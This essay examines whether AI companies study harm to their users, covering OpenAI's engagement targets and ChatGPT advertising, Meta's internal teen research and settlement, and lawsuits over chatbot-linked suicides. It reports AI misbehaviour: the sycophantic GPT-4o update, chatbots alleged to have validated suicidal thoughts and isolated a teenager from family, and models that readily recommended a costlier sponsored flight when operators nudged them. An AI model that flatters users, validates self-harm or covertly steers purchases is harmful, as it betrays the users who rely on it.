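These categories describe what Claude produced and leave out how it affected the user. If Claude drafts someone's tenth angry message to a former partner, the conversation would presumably count as personal use that produced a piece of writing. The January edition introduced five measures: the skills of the user and the AI, the difficulty of the task, how independently Claude worked, whether it succeeded, and what the work was for. None of them would show that a user was becoming isolated or had started to believe something false.

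The hourly data have a similar gap. Anthropic reports that requests for recipes peak at around 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at around 5 a.m., but not how many people regularly talk to Claude through the night. The same records could probably show this, and it would be more useful to someone studying compulsive use.

The June edition comes close to measuring harm in one area. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and, for about 9,700 of them, linked their answers to samples of their conversations. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year. Most (68%) said they were learning more with AI, and people who handed whole tasks to Claude were as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people were judging themselves and might be losing skills without noticing. The sample was also unusual, since only 12% were women and about 30% of those who gave an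 occupation worked in computing or mathematics.

The survey matters to the charge of neglect because it shows that Anthropic can ask thousands of customers how they are doing and compare the answers with how they use Claude. The published results are about work: pay, job security, skills and hopes for the economy. Adding a few standard questions about loneliness and sleep, and asking the same people again a year later, would produce much of the evidence that critics want. Anthropic has already done the hard technical part, though the additions would need more care over consent.

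It is fairer to criticize the overall choice of studies than to fault these ones, which are by economists, for answering economic questions. Anthropic concedes that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions", and its pilot gave outsiders a chance to ask their own. An Oxford group chose to study how people feel while using Claude. The group's early results link warmth from Claude to more positive users, and refusals to users who push back, but don't show which causes which. Anthropic could object to findings only on grounds such as privacy, confidentiality and accuracy, and it released the grouped data for all three projects.

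### Malicious use and harm by design

Malicious use is when someone sets out to do harm with a chatbot and the company tries to stop them. Harm by design comes from how the company built the product, and the user breaks no rule. The flattering GPT-4o update is a clear example of harm by design. OpenAI could not have fixed it by banning anyone, and it would never have appeared in a report on banned accounts.

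Critics object that misuse reports cast the user as the wrongdoer and the company as the defender. The choice of subjects can also serve the company's interests. Distillation, one of Anthropic's seven areas, mainly harms Anthropic itself. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered China-linked accounts that spread complaints about data centres and, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI may well be right about who ran the accounts, but it had a business interest in discrediting their message. Companies do not have the same incentive to investigate their own design decisions.

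The reply is that misuse hurts real people, most of whom never agreed to a chatbot's terms of service. The operations in Anthropic's September report included fake dating apps that defrauded their users and surveillance systems built to identify dissidents. In one intrusion, attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency. A company that cared only about hypothetical future models would not assign skilled staff to investigate such cases or publish evidence that criminals found its product useful.

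That reply answers the broad charge that companies ignore present harm. It doesn't answer the narrower charge, because research on scammers can't show whether a chatbot is good for the people who use it as intended. The two kinds of harm overlap, since a company decides how readily its model helps a scammer and how easily a banned user can open a new account. But the misuse reports seldom treat those decisions as the cause of the harm.

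### OpenAI's statement on violence

Violence is harder to classify, because a person who threatens others may also be in a crisis that the chatbot has made worse. OpenAI described its approach in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), which opens by mentioning mass shootings, threats against public officials and bombing attempts. The statement doesn't name any attack, so readers can't tell from it which events prompted it or whether any of the attackers had used ChatGPT.

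Reviewers can still ban accounts and report imminent threats to the police, as they could in August 2025, but OpenAI's new statement gives more detail about how it decides. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI may report someone even if they have not stated a target, a method and a time. Banned users can appeal. The company said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it would notify if they seemed to need support.

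Looser criteria should catch more dangerous people, but they will also expose more people who were writing fiction or venting anger to a visit from the police. Outsiders can't judge that balance from the statement, which gives no figures for conversations flagged, accounts banned, police referrals or false alarms. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it can produce such numbers.

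## Meta's internal research on teenagers

A leak in 2021 and a series of lawsuits have exposed years of Meta's research on how Facebook and Instagram affect young people. Outsiders rarely see a technology company's unpublished research, and Meta is the main exception. Critics of AI companies cite the case as a precedent. Meta employed the kind of researchers these critics want chatbot companies to have, and those researchers found signs of harm. Many of their findings became public only through the leak or court filings, and were later used as evidence against the company.

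### What the researchers found

Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, disclosed the first large batch of documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls' (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). State attorneys general then investigated, and 33 states sued in 2023.

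One of the experiments at issue was Project Daisy, which tested hiding the number of likes on a post. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, Meta ran it in January 2020, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. An unhappy girl may have fewer friends to like her posts, so an experiment was the right way to test whether like counts cause harm. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive.

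The states alleged that Meta also estimated that hiding like counts would cost it 1% of its advertising revenue, and then declined to make hidden counts the default. Their complaint is much stronger if the experiment found a benefit that Meta thought wasn't worth the lost revenue. If it found no clear benefit, keeping the counts visible by default was an ordinary business decision. Outsiders could have judged which was the case if Meta had published the full results at the time.

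A second study tested the effects of taking a break from Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta ran it in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, under the name Project Mercury. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta allege that the company shut the research down after this result.

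*Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, says that Meta blamed harmful media coverage for its decision to end the study. If Meta meant that bad press had influenced the participants, its concern was reasonable. They knew they had left Facebook, and someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have responded by running a better study instead of stopping. One employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would "look like tobacco companies" that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

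The court filings also include Meta's surveys. In 2018, its researchers questioned 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 55% as mildly addicted to social media and 3.1% as severely addicted. The smaller figure is more worrying, because a label that fits more than half of all users probably covers a lot of ordinary use. In a 2021 survey, more than 8% of respondents aged 13 to 15 said that in the past week they had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves or threaten to. This result is harder to dismiss than a mood score because the children were recalling a specific event.

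The plaintiffs chose these documents to win a case, so the selection may give a lopsided picture of Meta's research. If it does, Meta could correct that picture by publishing the rest.

### What Meta did with the findings

Platformer reports that Meta "dramatically curtailed" its internal research and data sharing after Haugen's disclosures. CNBC, as quoted by the blogger Currier, also reported that the company clamped down on its research teams. But the leak cannot fully explain Meta's reluctance to publish bad news, because the study with Nielsen took place a year earlier.

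Some work on teenagers' well-being continued. George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked for just under a year in 2022 and 2023 on an Instagram team devoted to it. He testified that only 0.165% of teenagers, or about one in 600, turned on an optional prompt to take a break after a long spell of scrolling. He said that when he raised this, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". This is one former employee's account of a conversation, but the adoption figure looks bad for Meta regardless, because the company could have turned the prompts on by default, as it has now agreed to do.

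According to the filings, Meta's growth team had worked out by 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made accounts private by default. The Tech Oversight Project says that Meta held back for this reason and began to introduce such defaults only in 2024.

If these accounts are right, Meta studied harm to its users, kept unfavourable results to itself and often failed to act on them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found similar secrecy when it compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. The companies' public safety claims consistently differed from their internal data, so the legal duty to report risks did not make them disclose the most useful evidence.

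### The verdicts and the settlement

Meta lost two jury trials in the same week of March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that harmed a young user (NYU, *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling*, 2026). It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Stanford Law School, *Architectural Negligence*, 2026).

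In August, the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a "public nuisance" and ordered it to pay another $567 million to remedy the harm. The judge found that Facebook and Instagram were a significant factor in the state's youth mental health crisis, though not the only one (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

Eberly writes in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that internal records played an important role in both March verdicts. In New Mexico, Damon McCoy of New York University and a research centre linked to the university also contributed their own research, so Meta would have faced some scientific evidence even if it had never studied its users.

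The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with four states seeking roughly $200 billion. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It guaranteed about $12 billion over ten years and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, CNBC's total of $16.7 billion leaves out about $459 million for older privacy claims, while Meta's figure of roughly $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas.

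Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The Daily Journal reports that she first questioned the parties about ways around the new parental controls. Each state needs its own consent judgment before it receives any guaranteed money, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta denies the allegations, and the judgment is not an admission of liability. It also leaves unresolved thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

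Some later figures overstate what the research on teenagers cost Meta. The $42 billion total in Olson (2026), *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, includes a $25 billion ruling from October. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that this ruling punished Meta for false statements about data privacy. Well over half of the total therefore has little to do with harm to teenagers.

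### What outsiders will learn from the settlement

The settlement requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers, limit their time on its apps to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and block access overnight. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

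The public will see much less than the auditor. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, add that Meta can remove anything it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential" from the public summaries. They rightly find this troubling in a case about buried data. Parents and researchers will largely depend on the states to tell them whether Meta keeps its promises.

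The audits also mostly concern whether Meta has carried out the measures. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, wants an independent assessment of the harm that young people experience. Without one, Meta could introduce every required feature and nobody outside the company would know whether teenagers were better off.

Meta has said that an independent research foundation will help to fill this gap. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* quotes a company statement that the settlement would establish the foundation and that Meta would share consenting users' data with it. But Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack found no obligation in the settlement to create the foundation. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), which lists the main terms,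 doesn't mention it either. Meta may well create the foundation, but if the company then gave researchers little or no data, the states probably could not enforce the promise.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The comparison is hardly needed for Meta, because it has its own chatbots. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that McCoy's evidence in New Mexico cited internal tests in which these chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. "Up to" presumably refers to the worst result, and testers often try to provoke failures, so this is not a rate for ordinary conversations. But the case shows that a company's tests of its chatbots can end up in court, as Meta's studies of social media have.

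Like Meta, OpenAI, Google and other chatbot companies have many young users, hold the records that a good study would need, and can make more money when people use their products more. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to protect children.

Chatbots may harm teenagers quite differently from social media. Like counts can hurt a teenager by inviting comparison with other people, whereas a chatbot mostly affects people through its replies in private conversations. Meta's findings are therefore weak evidence that chatbots harm teenagers, but much better evidence of how a company may behave once it suspects that its product harms them.

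The law also treats the two kinds of product differently. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Lawyers in the cases against Meta avoided this shield by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts. An expert quoted in Harvard Gazette (2026) expected Meta to argue on appeal that Section 230 should have protected it in the Los Angeles case.

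A win for Meta on that point might do little for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* contrasts social media companies, which have long claimed to be neutral hosts of other people's content, with AI companies, whose models generate content. When ChatGPT gives a teenager dangerous advice, OpenAI's model has written that advice. AI companies may therefore be more exposed than Meta was, and lawyers are already using the argument about design against them.

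AI companies have also published more of their unflattering research. A plaintiff would find it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding its findings on heavy use or its estimates of users in distress. The plaintiff could more easily argue that OpenAI knew about a danger and responded too slowly, and the employees' accounts of how its break reminders lapsed would support that argument.

### Whether it was safer not to know

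A cautious lawyer could conclude from Meta's losses that a company should avoid studying harm to its users. The research gave plaintiffs a record of what Meta knew and when. Eberly warns that the legal risk may make some AI executives less willing to support similar work.

Staying silent did not protect Meta, though. Haugen disclosed some of the findings, courts forced the release of others, and people outside the company also produced evidence. According to the passage of the states' complaint that Platformer quotes, Meta's researchers discussed how to keep their studies from revealing users under 13. The states cited even those discussions as evidence that the company knew it had users that young.

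Much of the damage to Meta came from the difference between its research and its public statements. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said that the internal findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks, and prompt publication would have weakened that claim. It would have helped less against claims about harmful design unless Meta had also changed the apps, because a company that publishes evidence of harm and leaves the product alone has documented that it knew about the harm.

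Silence was less clearly a financial mistake. The maximum settlement is about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That is slightly less than the 1% of advertising revenue that Meta allegedly expected to lose by hiding like counts. The comparison is rough, because Meta must now hide the counts from teenagers as well as pay, and it still faces other lawsuits. But it also kept the extra revenue for more than six years, so on these figures alone the delay may have been profitable.

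One provision of the settlement makes it safer for Meta to look for a problem. To find children under 13, Meta may have to analyse their personal data, which could break children's privacy law. According to ComplexDiscovery, the settling attorneys general promised not to sue over data that Meta keeps only to detect and remove these users. The promise doesn't cover data used for advertising or marketing. Meta's duty to build a detection model depends on this promise. Lawmakers could offer AI companies similar protection for studies of harm to their users, on condition that they publish the results. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies could use it to keep damaging evidence out of court.

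## Engagement targets and advertising in chatbots

In Meta's choice about like counts, teenagers' welfare conflicted with advertising revenue. ChatGPT carried no advertising until 2026, but by then OpenAI had spent three years tracking how often people used it.

### How usage became a goal

An engagement metric measures how often or how long people use a product; daily active users is one example. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some staff objected because they were used to judging a system by how impressive its demonstrations were. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and the flattering version of GPT-4o won its A/B test partly on that measure.

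In October 2025, the usage goal came into open tension with safety. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o two months earlier, and some users found the less validating model cold. Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every day, so this meant adding at least 10 million.

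The memo doesn't show that OpenAI meant to weaken its safeguards, since a company can attract 5% more people with faster answers or better search. But its description of the safer model as part of the problem gave staff a reason to make the model more ingratiating.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Most users probably do return because they find it useful, but people also return to things they would rather give up. In OpenAI's trial with MIT, those who used ChatGPT longest each day had the worst results. OpenAI could identify users who would rather use it less by asking heavy users whether they want to cut down. It doesn't seem to have publicly defined healthy engagement or said what level of use it would consider unhealthy.

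### Advertising in ChatGPT

Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, recalls that Sam Altman once described advertising as a "last resort". In December 2025, Altman even paused work on it with an internal "code red", according to PPC Land. The pause was short. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test and set out five principles:

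- Advertising supports the company's mission by paying for wider access.
- Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts trust ahead of revenue.

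The last principle is compatible with the Code Orange memo, because someone who asks one question a day and someone who talks for six hours each count as one daily active user. But the principle rules out only one of the engagement metrics that worry critics.

The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. During the test, OpenAI excluded accounts it believed belonged to minors and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

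Advertising then grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026) reports a preliminary American test of 50,000 prompts in which ads appeared on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that speak for a business and open when someone clicks its ad.

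OpenAI says its measures of trust have held up throughout, but it doesn't say in these announcements what they are. Measures of trust also wouldn't show whether an ad had reached someone it could hurt. For example, WeightWatchers advertises in ChatGPT, and its ads could seriously harm a person with an eating disorder. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes guardrails that assess each conversation and help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable ones. Outsiders would need to know how often those guardrails fail, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have released that figure.

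### Hitzig's resignation and Anthropic's pledge

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on OpenAI's pricing and early safety policies for two years, resigned on the day the test began. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig accepts in the essay, republished by DT Next, that advertising can pay for wide access to an expensive technology. She objects to basing the advertising on an archive of medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that people confided partly because they thought the chatbot had no ulterior motive.

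Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles and later ones to break them, because ad revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. She compared this to Facebook, which once let users vote on policy changes and later stopped. So far, her prediction is partly right. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had changed its ad rules four times since March and now allowed some health and finance advertising. However, OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from health topics covered only the test period, and accepting a health advertiser is different from placing its ad beside a conversation about an illness. No evidence has emerged that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, which would be a much more serious breach.

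She also wrote that OpenAI already optimised for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. The memo supports the claim about daily active users, but the claim about flattery is her inference, and it fits the GPT-4o update better than it fits GPT-5.

Hitzig suggested three ways to limit the incentive: a surcharge on business customers to subsidise free access, an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a trust or cooperative that controls the data on users' behalf. The board would do most to address her fear, since OpenAI can currently rewrite its rules whenever it likes.

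Five days before the test, Anthropic had promised that Claude would stay free of advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A chatbot without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider what it could sell. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled ads would tempt a company to maximise how long users stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

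The argument is sound, but the pledge cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and Hitzig points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic also did not rule out changing the pledge, and promised only to be open about its reasons if it did.

### What subscriptions and advertising reward

A subscriber to an ad-free plan pays the same for ten minutes a month as for a hundred hours, and every extra answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. The company wants subscribers to use the chatbot enough to renew, but gains nothing directly from longer sessions. If advertisers pay each time an ad appears, the company earns more when users talk to the chatbot for longer. PPC Land reports that OpenAI first charged $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each. At that price, a user who saw ten ads a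 day would bring in about $18 a month.

OpenAI has since switched to charging for most campaigns by click or by result, such as a purchase. This gives it less reason to prolong conversations in general and more reason to encourage shopping. A four-hour conversation about a divorce would earn very little, especially if the guardrails keep ads out. But OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads, so a personal conversation could still bring in revenue later.

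A chatbot could also steer people towards sponsored products in its answers, and current models would probably do so if their operators asked. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a gentle nudge from the operator led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In twelve models, a short request from the user for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations. OpenAI says it does not nudge ChatGPT this way. The experiment shows that users' protection depends on the company's policy, because the models themselves readily follow such nudges.

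For now, OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by showing that person ads. Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users comes to less than $1 per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that only about 35 million of 800 million weekly users paid for the Plus or Pro plan in late 2025.

OpenAI had a usage target before it had any advertisers, presumably because people subscribe after the chatbot has become a habit. Anthropic has the same interest in subscribers who keep coming back. Advertising adds to the pressure to increase usage, as critics say, but banning ads would leave much of that pressure in place.

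### A model of the decision to study harm

If a company earns more when people use its product more, it may prefer not to learn that heavy use hurts them. A simple model shows when that preference wins. Suppose that a study costs c and finds harm with probability p. If it does, the company gains b, perhaps by fixing the product before customers leave. But with probability q the finding reaches a court and costs the company L. The study pays only if

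pb > c + pqL

These numbers are invented, and the amounts could be in millions of dollars. Let p = 0.3, b = 40, c = 2, q = 0.2 and L = 300. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 300 = 20, so the company loses 8 on average by doing the study. The table shows what happens when one value changes.

| Change (invented numbers) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the study pay? |
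|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | No |
| The study is free | 12 | 18 | No |
| Harm is twice as likely | 24 | 38 | No |
| A finding is half as likely to reach a court | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| The company pays a penalty of 10 if it doesn't study | 22 | 20 | Yes |

Any penalty above 8 reverses the choice. In practice the company would weigh the chance of getting caught, so if regulators caught only one offender in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 80.

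The cost of the study hardly matters here, so research grants to companies would do little to solve the problem. The third row is more troubling because each discovery of harm is worth 40 to the company but brings an expected legal loss of 60. The company does worse the more likely it is to find harm, so it has the most reason not to look when it strongly suspects harm.

The result depends on L, which should include only the loss the study adds, because a company that had studied nothing could still lose in court. If the company would lose 150 without the study and 300 with it, L is 150. The expected cost then falls to 11, and the study is financially worthwhile.

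The model also includes only the company's gains and losses. If a discovery would spare customers harm worth 200, the study is worth doing from everyone else's point of view.

### How well the model fits

Meta's cuts to its research after the 2021 leak fit the model well, since the leak showed that q was higher than the company had thought. The research around ChatGPT's advertising fits too, because a study that helps to sell ads has a large b and almost no L. OpenAI is working with measurement firms on experiments that compare geographic areas to find out whether ads cause extra purchases, and one firm has already reported a statistically significant increase for a wellness brand. Studies of heavy use lack this kind of causal evidence. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything similar on whether the buyers were glad of their purchases.

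The trial with MIT is harder to explain. OpenAI published its unflattering results while its product team judged success partly by how often people returned. The legal risk may have looked small in 2024, before families had begun to sue over suicides, but the company published its estimates of users in distress two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, when a finding was very likely to reach a court. Anthropic also reported that users often approve of conversations that may weaken their judgement, though publishing this was hardly in its commercial interest.

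Lawsuits may raise b, because a company under attack needs to show that it is acting. That would reconcile the model with the evidence, but a model can fit any outcome if its numbers are changed after each case.

It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have had their own reasons for the trial. One described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The calculation may have mattered more when the product team decided what to do with the results.

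The model is better at predicting which studies companies choose. A benchmark of chatbot replies produces little that a plaintiff could use, while a year-long study of heavy users might produce a great deal. Companies have published many such benchmarks and almost no long studies of heavy users. But benchmarks are also much quicker and cheaper, so fear of lawsuits is probably only part of the reason.

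### The plan for erotic conversations

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts to advise it and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Hours later, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he hadn't warned his staff and that he suggested the feature would increase growth and revenue. An outside expert quoted in O'Brien's *Dating chatbot expert* (2025) also expected it to bring in "quick money".

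Altman defended the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults", which is a reasonable principle, but the change would have lifted a ban that dated from the Replika episode. The company announced the product before it knew how erotica might affect users' well-being, which it said it would ask the new council.

The council's answer was unanimous, according to the Journal's reporting, as summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Members warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, the system that estimates users' ages misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million teenagers. OpenAI replied that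 its system met industry standards and that no such system could be infallible.

OpenAI kept working on the feature despite the warning. It had planned a December release, postponed it several times, and put the feature on hold indefinitely in late March 2026. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, says OpenAI told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. It adds that employees had questioned whether the product suited OpenAI's mission, and that investors thought the commercial gain might not justify the risk to its reputation. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company also had trouble training the models. That week, OpenAI was also closing its Sora video app to concentrate on its main products.

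OpenAI had so many reasons to stop that nobody outside the company can tell how much the experts' advice mattered. The council could advise but had no veto, much like the testers who disliked the flattering GPT-4o update. Investors' concerns suggest that fear of scandal and lawsuits, which in the model discourages research, can also discourage a risky launch.

In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's adult content option still had no release date. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the long-term research it said it wanted, or a plan for doing it.

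## Lawsuits and regulation as a cause of company research

Some of OpenAI's most important disclosures came soon after a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a draft law, as would be expected if AI companies studied harm to their users only when forced. OpenAI's project with MIT and Anthropic's research on its users are harder to explain that way.

### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

The first well-known suits over a chatbot's effect on young users were against Character.AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, describes two of them. In October 2024, a wrongful death suit in Florida alleged that Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had withdrawn from real life and told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts before he died. Another suit, reported that December, alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old in Texas to harm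 himself.

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents brought what their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o made 16-year-old Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, concerning six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), these suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

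By 1 December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 such cases together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this stricter standard doesn't apply. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy before safety was a design choice, and that bad design choices are product defects.

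What OpenAI knew will also matter. Daily Journal reports that a federal judge, Seeborg, refused to pause a separate wrongful death case while the state cases continue. He did so partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Research on users could provide evidence of what the company knew, as it did against Meta.

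State governments have mostly accused OpenAI of deception. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions.

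The states also list OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, so neglect of research is part of the deception they allege. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and that some of their demands would restrict self-improving AI unless its developers can show it is aligned with human values. The states evidently don't think concern about future models competes with concern about present ones.

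OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

No court appears to have found that ChatGPT caused a user's death, and Seeborg's ruling was procedural. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not alerted the police to the shooter's account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a claim that the safety team recommended alerting the police and that executives responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes this. If the claim is true, the safety team had already found the danger, and the company failed to act on it.

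### Which came first

The table sets the main legal events beside the companies' releases.

| Date | Legal event | Company release | Did legal pressure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | First Character.AI suit | OpenAI and MIT begin their project | Probably not |
| January 2025 | California lawmakers propose SB 243, on companion chatbots | | |
| March 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish their results | Yes, though the work was already under way |
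| June 2025 | | Anthropic's count of emotional conversations | Only on other companies |
| August 2025 | Raine v. OpenAI | | |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI's 120-day plan | Yes, by about a week |
| 10 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission demands information | | |
| 13 October 2025 | SB 243 becomes law | | |
| 27 October 2025 | | OpenAI's estimates of users in distress | Yes |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | | |
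| January 2026 | | Anthropic's study of disempowerment | Mostly on other companies |
| March 2026 | | Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments | Yes, but on a different subject |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic's study of personal guidance | Mostly on other companies |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | | |
| September 2026 | Adam's Law passes in California; British Columbia sues OpenAI | MentalHealthBench | Yes |
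| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | | |

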